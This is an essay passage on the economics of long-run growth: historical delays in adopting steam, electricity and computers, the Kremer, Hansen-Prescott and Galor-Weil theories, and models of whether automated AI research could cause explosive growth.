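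Steam took even longer. James Watt invented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts finds no appreciable effect on British growth until the railway age, which began in 1830. British steam engines supplied only about 35,000 horsepower in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, compared with 1.7 million in 1870. Water power long remained cheaper for most users, and the cost of steam power didn't halve until around the 1850s. By one estimate, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

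Computers contributed to growth sooner, although the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see them everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". Crafts used figures from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who found that computing and communications technology already added about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth before the mid-1990s, and more than twice as much in the late 1990s. Crafts himself estimated that before the 1920s electricity had added only about half of that 0.7 points a year. He thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from computers so soon.

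As with Toffler's waves, whether the delay has shrunk over time depends on where one starts each interval. The delay was about 60 years for steam and 35 or 40 for factory motors. For computers, it was about 25 years if one counts from the first microprocessors to the faster growth of the late 1990s. If one counts from the first electronic computers of the 1940s, it was about 50 years, and the delays no longer shrink steadily.

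### The case for another delay

In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) expects AI to follow the same course. Steam required workers to move into factories, electricity required new production lines, and computers required firms to reorganize their offices. He thinks AI will also need new ways of working and notes that it has so far added little to productivity. He accepts that the gains from AI will probably come faster than those from earlier technologies, since the gains from computers did, but he doubts growth will be as spectacular as some enthusiasts expect.

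One could reply that software spreads much faster than machinery. A company can start using a new AI model on its existing computers the day the model comes out. People had to redesign factories around motors, but AI might do much of the reorganizing itself, by rewriting a firm's software and redesigning its procedures.

The history of the motor supports only part of this reply. Some manufacturers were already building plants with new ways of distributing power in the late 1890s, more than twenty years before productivity surged, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. Most of the others were waiting for cheaper electricity or for their old plants to wear out, and better advice would not have changed that. In offices, which have less equipment to scrap, AI could well spread faster than motors did, but much of the old delay would remain in construction, transport and manufacturing.

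### Productivity that grows in equal steps

If new technologies take decades to spread, one might expect productivity to rise fairly steadily, with occasional changes of pace. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) found this pattern in total factor productivity (output from given amounts of labor and capital), with a steady amount added each year rather than a steady percentage. On a scale where American productivity was 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was 2.45% growth at first, but only about 1% sixty years later, when productivity had reached almost 2.5.

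In the equation g = s·y^B, where y is productivity, this means B is −1, so the growth rate halves whenever productivity doubles. Income per person can still rise by a larger amount each year, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

To test the idea, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the data for 1947 to 1983 and extended both to 2019. Both fitted the early years equally well, but the straight line gave a much better forecast. Over 129 years and 23 countries, ten-year forecasts that assumed exponential growth had errors 30% to 60% larger than those that assumed linear growth. Most of the countries grew fast after the Second World War and slowed down in the 1970s, so they are not 23 independent tests. Any method that predicts falling growth rates will do well on such a record.

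The amount added to productivity each year has changed a few times. In the United States, Philippon finds one change since 1890, around 1930, after factories had electrified. For earlier periods he uses British income per person and finds changes in the late 1600s and around 1830. Nearly all the long-run acceleration comes from these changes, which he connects with major new technologies.

If AI caused the next break, the effect could be large without being a spike. In one of Philippon's data series, US productivity stood at 3 in 2020 and was rising by 0.0276 a year, or about 0.9%. If AI tripled that annual gain, growth would jump to 2.8%, then fall to 1.4% by the time productivity had doubled, 36 years later. Explosive growth would require the annual gain to keep increasing.

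Slow adoption can also make the economic effect of a sudden invention gradual. Suppose the world economy would otherwise grow by 3% a year, and people adopt an invention at a steady pace over ten years. To raise growth to 30% a year over that decade, the invention would have to multiply output about tenfold. If adoption took thirty years, the invention would have to multiply output about a thousandfold, even if inventing it had taken only a day.

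## Growth theory on why the past accelerated and then stopped

The equation g = s·y^B describes growth that speeds up as the economy gets bigger, but it doesn't explain why. A forecaster needs an explanation as well as a good fit, because the explanation indicates what would end the acceleration. Kremer's model explains smooth acceleration, while two other well-known models produce something closer to a single switch from slow to fast growth.

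### More people, more ideas

Kremer began with an economy in which output depends on technology, people and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·p^(1−λ)·T^λ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population, T is land and λ is land's share in production. Dividing by p gives income per person:

Y/p = A·(T/p)^λ

As in the model that Bouscasse and colleagues applied to English wages, income falls as more people share the land.

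Next, Kremer assumed that population grows when income is above a subsistence level, m, and shrinks when income is below it. Population therefore settles where income equals m. With the amount of land set to 1, that gives

p = (A/m)^(1/λ)

Kremer considered one-third a generous estimate of land's share. At that value, doubling the level of technology eventually multiplies the population by eight and leaves everyone as poor as before, so population grows three times as fast as technology.

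His last assumption concerns inventors. Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, however many other people there are. Once someone has invented a better plow, every farmer can copy it, and the invention costs no more if a million farmers use it than if ten do. Twice as many people therefore improve everyone's technology twice as fast. If q measures how inventive each person is, technology grows at the rate q·p, and population grows at the rate

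(q/λ)·p

Suppose that 100 million people improve technology by 0.02% a year, and population then grows by 0.06% a year. When there are 200 million people, technology improves by 0.04% a year and population grows by 0.12%. This is von Foerster's hyperbola with B = 1, but it only requires people to copy one another, not to form ever larger coalitions.

There is fairly good evidence that better technology used to increase population rather than income per person. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) cites China, where sophisticated farming gave high yields but left living standards near subsistence, and Ireland, where the potato fed a much larger population without making it better off. *Unified Growth Theory* (Galor, 2025) lists supporting studies of about a dozen countries. England fits this pattern less well, since Broadberry estimates that its output per head rose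 long before the Industrial Revolution.

One objection is that China and India had the most people but did not lead modern invention. Kremer replied that ideas cross borders, so a country's technology depends little on its own population. Belgium, for example, was richer than Zaire because it could make better use of other people's inventions. He accepted that poverty may make people less inventive, but in his model income stays at subsistence while population grows, so each person remains as inventive as before and the total number of ideas rises.

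Technology might also have accelerated by itself, with each invention making the next one easier regardless of population. Kremer calculated that the growth rate of technology would have to rise with the cube of its level to match the historical record. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so on this account it should have grown eight times as fast, but no such acceleration occurred.

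### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer also found a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster.

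By 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the regions' technology ranked in the same order as their land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then mainland Australia, where people lived by foraging. Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

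| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the constant) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be one in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included. But this calculation rules out only luck, and other differences between the regions could have helped produce the same ranking. A larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, more than half of Australia is desert, and people had lived in the Old World far longer than in the Americas. Five regions are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

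The model predicts the order of the regions better than it predicts their population densities. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. It also puts the Old World so close to its singularity in 1500 that raising the constant q/λ by less than 1% would make the predicted population infinite before Columbus sailed. For this comparison, Kremer needed a value of the constant about six times the one he got from world population data. He suggested that a low population estimate for 10,000 BC and differences in land quality could explain part of the mismatch, but accepted that his simple equation might also be wrong.

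Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability, as might happen if a small population has too few experts to pass on every skill. This supports the idea that population size affects technology, but not necessarily that growth accelerated smoothly. A large region is also more likely to discover farming early, so a single jump to farming could have put the Old World and the Americas ahead.

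### From land to factories

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, explained the Industrial Revolution as a change of technology. In their model, people can produce the same good in two ways. Family farms use land, labor and capital, while factories use only labor and capital. Both methods improve at constant rates, but at first factories are too unproductive to be worth running. They become profitable when

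F > (r/θ)^θ·(w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

F is the productivity of factories, w is the wage, r is the cost of renting capital and θ is capital's share in factory production, which Hansen and Prescott set at 0.4. The right-hand side is what it would cost to make one unit of output in a factory with a productivity of 1. In the farming economy, population growth keeps wages constant and the cost of capital doesn't change either, so this threshold stays fixed. If factory methods keep improving, they must eventually pass it.

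In the simulation, population grows by about 0.3% a year before the switch, and living standards stay flat. Production then shifts to factories so fast that within three generations farms use less than 1% of labor and capital. Because land no longer limits production, income per person eventually grows by about 2% a year. Total output grows faster during the transition than after it, because population also grows by up to 2% a year for a time.

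The model matches the falling importance of land, which Bouscasse and colleagues also found in England. American farmland was worth 88% of a year's national output in 1870 and 9% in 1990.

But the model assumes the most important part of the story without explaining it. Factory productivity rises by 52% every generation, compared with 3% for farms, even before anyone has built a factory. Roodman's objection that each of Hanson's growth modes must have been growing invisibly for ages applies here too. The model also takes the rise and fall of population growth from historical data, and Hansen and Prescott say their theory "is silent as to why this occurs."

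### From more children to better-educated ones

Galor and Weil explain both the takeoff and the fall in births by how parents use their limited time for raising children. Parents can have more children or educate the ones they have. When technology barely changes, schooling is of little use because children can learn all they need by watching their parents. When technology changes quickly, what they learn this way goes out of date, and a child who can work out how to use new methods has an advantage.

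In their model, technology improves faster if there are more people or if people are better educated. The economy then passes through three stages:

1. A small population improves technology so slowly that parents don't pay for education. Better technology leads only to more people.
2. The population becomes large enough that an educated, fast-growing society could sustain itself. But the uneducated state is also stable, so the economy stays there.
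3. The population grows so large that technology improves quickly even without schooling. Parents begin to educate their children, who speed up technology further, which makes education more valuable still. The uneducated state is no longer stable.

At first, rising incomes let parents afford both more children and more schooling, so population growth speeds up. Later, the advantage of education becomes so large that parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Galor compares the process to water in a kettle, which heats steadily for a long time before it boils.

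English birth rates fit the later part of this account, falling from about 154 a year per thousand women of childbearing age in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. It is less clear that schooling started the takeoff, because English productivity had been growing since about 1600. Galor and Weil caution that their model doesn't fully apply to countries developing today, which can import technology and medicine instead of waiting for their own populations to reach a threshold.

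The three theories imply different shapes:

| Theory | Before industry | Transition | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Population growth speeds up smoothly | A continuation of the earlier acceleration | Population growth slows as people get richer |
| Hansen and Prescott | Slow, steady population growth | A switch lasting about three generations | Steady growth in income |
| Galor and Weil | Population growth speeds up very slowly | A rapid change once population passes a threshold | Steady growth if population levels off |

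All three are consistent with thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a steep rise, so the famous chart of income per person can't be used to distinguish them. They differ on whether population growth was accelerating before 1700, the period with the worst data. Kremer disliked models with a sharp break because they typically make few predictions about when the break will come. He also thought it odd to classify a period that produced the wheel, the plow and Euclidean geometry as stagnation.

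### Output stops producing people

In Kremer's model, the acceleration eventually causes its own end. Population can grow only so fast, however much food there is, so once technology improves quickly enough, income rises above subsistence. Kremer assumed, as modern evidence suggests, that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. This change, the demographic transition, breaks the loop in which more output produced more people and more people produced more ideas.

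Western Europe's growth shows the loop weakening. According to Galor and Weil, population growth was about two-thirds of output growth between 1500 and 1820, 40% between 1820 and 1870, and 20% between 1929 and 1990. The rest of output growth raised income per person.

The blogger Scott Alexander used this mechanism to explain why the world economy left its hyperbolic path around 1960, when world population did the same. Industrial societies replaced the missing workers with machines, but a tractor that does the work of extra farmhands doesn't supply the ideas those people would have had. On this view, the Industrial Revolution may have been the time when economic growth started making people richer instead of more numerous, rather than a sudden burst of progress.

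Alexander's explanation works well for population but only partly for technology. Children born in the late 1960s were too young to invent anything when growth slowed in the 1970s. The world's population has almost tripled since 1960, so in Kremer's simplest model technology should now be improving almost three times as fast. It isn't, so something else must have held it back. Alexander allowed for a second cause, that people find the easy ideas first.

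### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by splitting growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

In a 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers in the United States by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. By this measure, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth across the economy had fallen by almost half. Each researcher therefore contributed one forty-first as much to the growth rate as before. They described this as research productivity halving every 13 years, in a passage Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*.

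"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports falling research productivity in narrower fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the companies studied. These cases matter because spreading researchers over ever more products could lower the national figures even if each product were still as easy to improve as before.

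One weakness of the national estimate is that its spending figures include software, music, books and films, which may do little for measured productivity. The result also depends on counting an idea as a percentage improvement. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", and an OECD chapter notes that many researchers don't frame the question their way. Part of the decline may reflect the equal yearly steps that Philippon found, but not all of it, because effort rose so much that each researcher now adds far less even in absolute terms.

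### Running to keep up

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's coauthors, had already proposed a way to reconcile steady growth with harder ideas. In a slightly simplified version of the equation that Kremer takes from him, technology grows at the rate

q·R/A^h

R is the number of researchers, and h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the level of technology, A, rises. If h = 0, a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate. If h is above zero, the growth rate stays constant only if R grows as fast as A^h. The steady growth rate of technology is therefore the growth rate of R divided by h.

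In the United States, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year, while productivity in the economy grew by about 1.5% a year in the sixty years after 1947, according to Philippon's figures. This gives a rough estimate for h of a little over 3. With h = 3, doubling the level of technology makes the next 1% improvement eight times as hard. American research effort grew by 4.3% a year, which would sustain growth of about 1.4%. Growth looked steady because the number of researchers rose fast enough to offset the growing difficulty.

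The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes the same point. But the research workforce can't grow faster than the population forever, because the share of people who do research can't exceed 100%. If the workforce grew by only 1% a year, technology would eventually grow by about 0.3% a year.

If the workforce stopped growing, technology would still advance, but more and more slowly. If g is the growth rate, 1/g would rise by 3 each year, whereas in hyperbolic growth it falls by a fixed amount each year. Starting from 1.4%, growth would fall to 0.7% after 24 years and to 0.35% after 71 years. Poorer countries could postpone the slowdown by training many more scientists, and machines that did research would remove growth's dependence on births.

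### Whether ideas were always this hard to find

The explanation for the slowdown creates a problem for the explanation of the earlier acceleration. If ideas also got harder to find in the farming era, the feedback from population to technology was weaker than Kremer's simplest model implies. Using the whole population in place of R in Jones's equation, with population still held at subsistence, gives

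B = 1 − h·λ

| How fast ideas get harder (h) | B if land's share is 0.33 | B if land's share is 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.6 |

The larger land share is Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate for England before the Industrial Revolution. With h = 1, B is close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for the world economy. With h = 3, growth either stays constant or slows down, so it is not hyperbolic.

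Garfinkel warned in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that newer estimates of one of the model's key parameters, h, could have this effect, and that the result depends on the estimation method. Kremer compared technology with the whole population. He assumed that population in the leading economies grew by about 1% a year while technology grew by 2%, which gave him an h of only 0.6 and leaves most of the feedback in place. Using research effort instead of population gives an h of about 3, because research effort grew much faster.

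Counting everyone seems more reasonable for a world without laboratories, where any farmer might improve a tool or choose better seed. But Garfinkel also suspected that the model overstates how much early growth came from invention. Farmers could feed more people without new ideas, by clearing forests or planting crops that others had domesticated long before.

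## Growth models in which AI does the work

Kremer's acceleration ended when growing output stopped leading to more inventors. If machines could do research, growing output could again lead to more inventors, because a company can spend its profits on more computers. Most models of an AI takeoff build on this idea.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set out the argument in a form that later models develop:

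1. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas, so the growth rate rose.
2. Around 1880, the demographic transition broke this loop. Output per person in the richest countries has since grown by a roughly constant 2% a year.
3. Advanced AI could replace people both in producing goods and in research, and people can use output to build more AI systems.
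4. More ideas would then lead to more output, more AI systems and more ideas, so growth should speed up again.

If growth did not accelerate in the farming era, the argument loses its precedent, but the mechanism in steps 3 and 4 could still work. Step 3 is the most technologically demanding. An AI system that writes software and reports does not complete the feedback loop if the economy still needs people to repair roofs and run hospitals.

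Davidson asked whether AI could make world output grow by more than 30% a year by 2100, about ten times the recent rate. He found it "plausible but far from certain". He also considered stagnation highly plausible, because population growth is slowing. He based his case for explosive growth partly on the distant past and partly on models that economists built to explain steady modern growth. Those models also tend to predict explosive growth once he assumes that machines can replace workers very effectively.

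In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu similarly concluded that explosive growth is plausible, but saw no basis for high confidence. They gave three reasons to expect faster growth: people could expand an AI workforce as they expand other capital, they could do so quickly, and automating many tasks within a few years would itself raise output a great deal. The third is a one-time rise in the level of output, so it would stop adding to growth when the automation ended. They also weighed nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

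### Workers built from output

In a standard growth model, output depends on technology, capital and labor:

Y = A·K^θ·L^(1−θ)

K is capital, L is the number of workers, A is the level of technology and θ is capital's share of income. If θ is 0.4, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 32%, because the same workers have to run them all. Investment alone therefore can't keep growth going.

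If AI systems and robots do everything the workers did, firms can double K and L together, which doubles output. The equation becomes Y = A·M, where M is the total stock of machines, including those that replaced workers. If people reinvest a share i of output, M grows at the rate i·A, and growth no longer fades.

Suppose a robot, including its share of the factory and the power supply, costs as much as it produces in two years. If its owners reinvest half of what it makes, the number of robots grows by 25% a year. If a tenth of them wear out each year, growth falls to 15%, and the number doubles in about five years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a loop like this, in which robots build factories that make more robots. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically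 if machines could make copies of themselves, even without automated research.

Growth in this example is fast but steady. For it to accelerate, robots have to become cheaper or more productive, and this is where automated research comes in. Take Jones's equation, in which technology grows at the rate q·R/A^h, and let the number of researchers, R, grow in proportion to the stock of machines. The economy then approaches a hyperbola. When T years remain before the singularity, technology is growing at 1/T a year, the stock of machines at (1+h)/T and output at (2+h)/T. In terms of the equation g = s·y^B,

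B = 1/(2 + h)

Growth accelerates for any value of h, however hard ideas are to find. But when h is 3, roughly its value for the American economy, B is only 0.2. On this path, an economy growing by 10% a year would still be 50 years from its singularity, and one growing by 30% a year would be 17 years away.

This version leaves out land, minerals and everything else that people can't manufacture. When such resources earn a share λ of income, growth accelerates only if h·λ is less than 1. This is the same condition as in Kremer's model, with machines in place of people. At h = 3, the share must be less than a third. It is much lower than that in rich countries today, but it could rise if output grew a thousandfold and nothing could replace these resources.

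### Software that improves software

Robots and factories take time to build, but a faster loop might run inside AI companies, using chips they already own. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Software here means everything that improves AI without more hardware, such as better training methods. Once AI can do all of AI research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers.

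Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains that such a loop accelerates only if software efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency exactly doubles, growth is exponential. If it rises by less than that, each round of progress takes longer than the last.

In symbols, let the growth rate of software efficiency, A, be q·R^p/A^h, where p measures how well the R researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if p is 1, but raises it by only 41% if p is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. With a fixed number of chips, R is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(p−h). This is again the equation g = s·y^B, with B = p − h. Growth is hyperbolic if p is greater than h, or equivalently if r = p/h is greater than 1.

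Researchers can estimate r from the past by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several estimates. The table shows what some of them would imply if p were 1 and the first doubling after full automation took six months:

| Field | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to become a thousand times as efficient |
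|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 15% longer | 10 years |
| (threshold) | 1 | the same | 5 years |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 28% shorter | 21 months |

Eth and Davidson's own estimates of r range from 1 to 4. They concluded that r is probably above 1 and that the first systems able to automate AI research could create dramatically more advanced ones within months. Even at r = 4, though, a thousandfold gain takes 15 months in this example because the first doubling takes six. Progress within months also requires a quick first doubling.

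The estimates come from years when companies were buying many more chips, but the loop is supposed to run without such purchases. The difference matters because AI researchers use most of their computing power for experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments have been inconclusive.

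Some software improvements also help only on bigger computers. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better training methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest models, but only 1.5 in small ones. If past progress depended on growing computers, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. However, companies may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have bigger computers. Without that expectation, they might have found other methods.

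The value of p is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes the standard assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Nobody has observed a field whose workforce grew a millionfold in a few years. If p falls as the workforce grows, r could start well above 1 and drop below it partway through the explosion.

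### Half the economy for free

In the loops above, AI does all of the work, at least in research. Charles Jones argues that the gains will be modest until AI does nearly all of the work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his comparison with computers. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, and the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

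Jones explains this with weak links, tasks that are hard to replace and so limit everything else. Suppose that an economy does two kinds of work, X and Z, and currently spends half its income on each. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other by the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is one half, output is

Y = 1/(½·1/X + ½·1/Z)

If X and Z both equal 1, output is 1. If AI then makes X unlimited and free, 1/X drops to zero and output rises to 2. Half of the economy has become infinitely productive, and total output has only doubled. More generally, if AI makes tasks free that account for a share f of spending, output rises by a factor of

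(1/(1−f))^(ε/(1−ε))

| Tasks that become free | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | up 0.9% | up 2% | up 6% |
| Work done at a computer, one-third | up 19% | up 50% | 3.4 times |
| Half of output | up 35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of output | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive this formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and prefer ε = 0.3. At ε = 1 the gain is infinite, no matter how few tasks become free. Much of the disagreement about partial automation is therefore about the value of ε, and a fairly small change in it makes a large difference to the gain.

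The formula also assumes that every worker stays in the same job. If half of the economy's work became free, the people and machines that did it could move to the other half. This would double the output of the remaining tasks, and with ε = 0.5, total output would rise fourfold. Programmers can't quickly become nurses or electricians, so the table is a better guide to the first few years than to the long run.

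Jones and Tonetti also looked for weak links in the historical record. In American business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If companies had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened, even if the machines had kept improving. On this account, growth comes more from using machines for new tasks than from improving them at old ones.

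These results depend on how fast machines took over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this a "heroic measurement". If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The evidence about how much weak links mattered in the past is therefore much less secure than the formula for them.

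In Jones and Tonetti's projections, automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. The figures come from the preliminary March 2026 version of their paper. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. This fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it already differs substantially from the actual economy.

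In the slower scenario, whether machines can eventually do every task makes no noticeable difference to growth for the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti compared a version in which people always keep 3% of tasks with one in which machines take over all of them. In the long run, growth fades in the first version and explodes in the second.

Jones's broader essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), says that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post written after hearing Jones give a talk, calls much of the talk sensible but forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The fastest scenario Jones presented reached 13%. The post predicts earlier automation than Jones does, which is compatible with believing in weak links.

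### Loops that reinforce one another

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still help sustain a larger one. Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, and that 1% better chips speed up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. A loop accelerates if a 1% improvement speeds up further improvement by more than 1%. Neither field's loop accelerates alone, because a 1% improvement speeds up research in the same field by only 0.6%. But when both fields improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates.

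*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for explosive growth with any number of fields. Its model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. The effects of each field on every other form a matrix, and the combined strength of the loops is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This is the factor by which the whole system amplifies a balanced improvement. Growth is explosive if this factor is above 1.

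In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This answers Jones only conditionally, because he doubts that the remaining tasks will be automated that quickly.

The same reasoning applies to companies. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that spread between AI companies can make the whole industry's progress self-amplifying even when no single company's progress is. A test of one company's self-improvement loop could therefore miss an industry-wide acceleration.

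Cunningham and colleagues turn the condition into something that companies could measure. For a loop that runs only through software, they multiply three numbers:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better software on AI > 1

The return to research, r, is set at 1 because software efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, measures how good an AI system is. Doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, that 4.5-point gain must double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

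The actual productivity gain per point seems to be below the threshold. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's public Claude models gained 16 points, and Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which comes to 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think each new point has raised productivity more than the last, so the average understates the recent effect.

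The conclusion depends on r. With the estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold drops to about 8% a point, and the reported gains exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, r would be 2.1. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may have more than tripled, which would make r lower. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether the loop has started.

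Even a strong software loop might not cause an economic takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI research, mathematics and programming often have quick, clear tests of success. Progress in those fields could accelerate for years while AI remained mediocre at managing a building site.

### More researchers and better ones

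Standard models of the software loop treat many weak researchers as equal to fewer strong ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A model should therefore separate the efficiency of AI software from its capability. Efficiency determines how much work a chip can do on tasks that AI can already handle, while capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

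In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but growth is limited by the tasks people still have to do, as in Jones's account of weak links. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing.

The efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability condition compares how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks with how fast research effort grows. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the tasks humans still do hold research back more, so AI has to take them over faster to meet the condition. The estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and the threshold is again 1.

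Tadepalli estimated AI capability from the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI completes successfully half the time. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tracks this length. Each time it doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research that only people could do. If people still did half of the work, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. But the 60% comes from the lengths of 96 test tasks. Tasks with clear answers are easier to use in tests, so real research may include more long, vague problems than the tests do, and AI may be taking it over more slowly.

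Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges and leaves out limits on computing for training and experiments. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws, which is more informative than the 49% figure. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

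If Tadepalli is right, how quickly machines get cheaper to run matters more than whether they can do everything that researchers do. Popular arguments about an AI takeoff tend to focus on the second question.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the equation that all these models share. If the growth rate rises as a power of A, however small, there is always a singularity. But economists chose powers partly for convenience. Ord considers any rule, dA/dt = f(A), and finds the time to infinity by adding up the time spent at each level on the way:

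t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

There is a singularity only if this sum, taken from the present level to infinity, is finite. For f(A) = A·log(A), each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. If the first doubling takes a year, later ones take roughly a half, a third and a quarter of a year. The total has no limit, so A never becomes infinite. An economy on this path would still grow very fast, with the first ten doublings taking less than three years and the first thousand about seven and a half.

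Ord also points out that each trip around the loop takes time, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. If this generation time is fixed, there can be no singularity, however large the improvements. If successive generations take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, infinitely many fit into a year. A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink rapidly towards zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit once research is fast enough.

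The time needed for training runs and physical experiments probably can't shrink towards zero, so a literal singularity is unlikely. Nobody in the debate seems to expect one, though, and a minimum generation time still allows a great deal of growth. If each generation of AI took a month and were ten times as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise a trillionfold in a year. A minimum generation time is therefore not very reassuring unless gains of that size run out.

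### From land to labor

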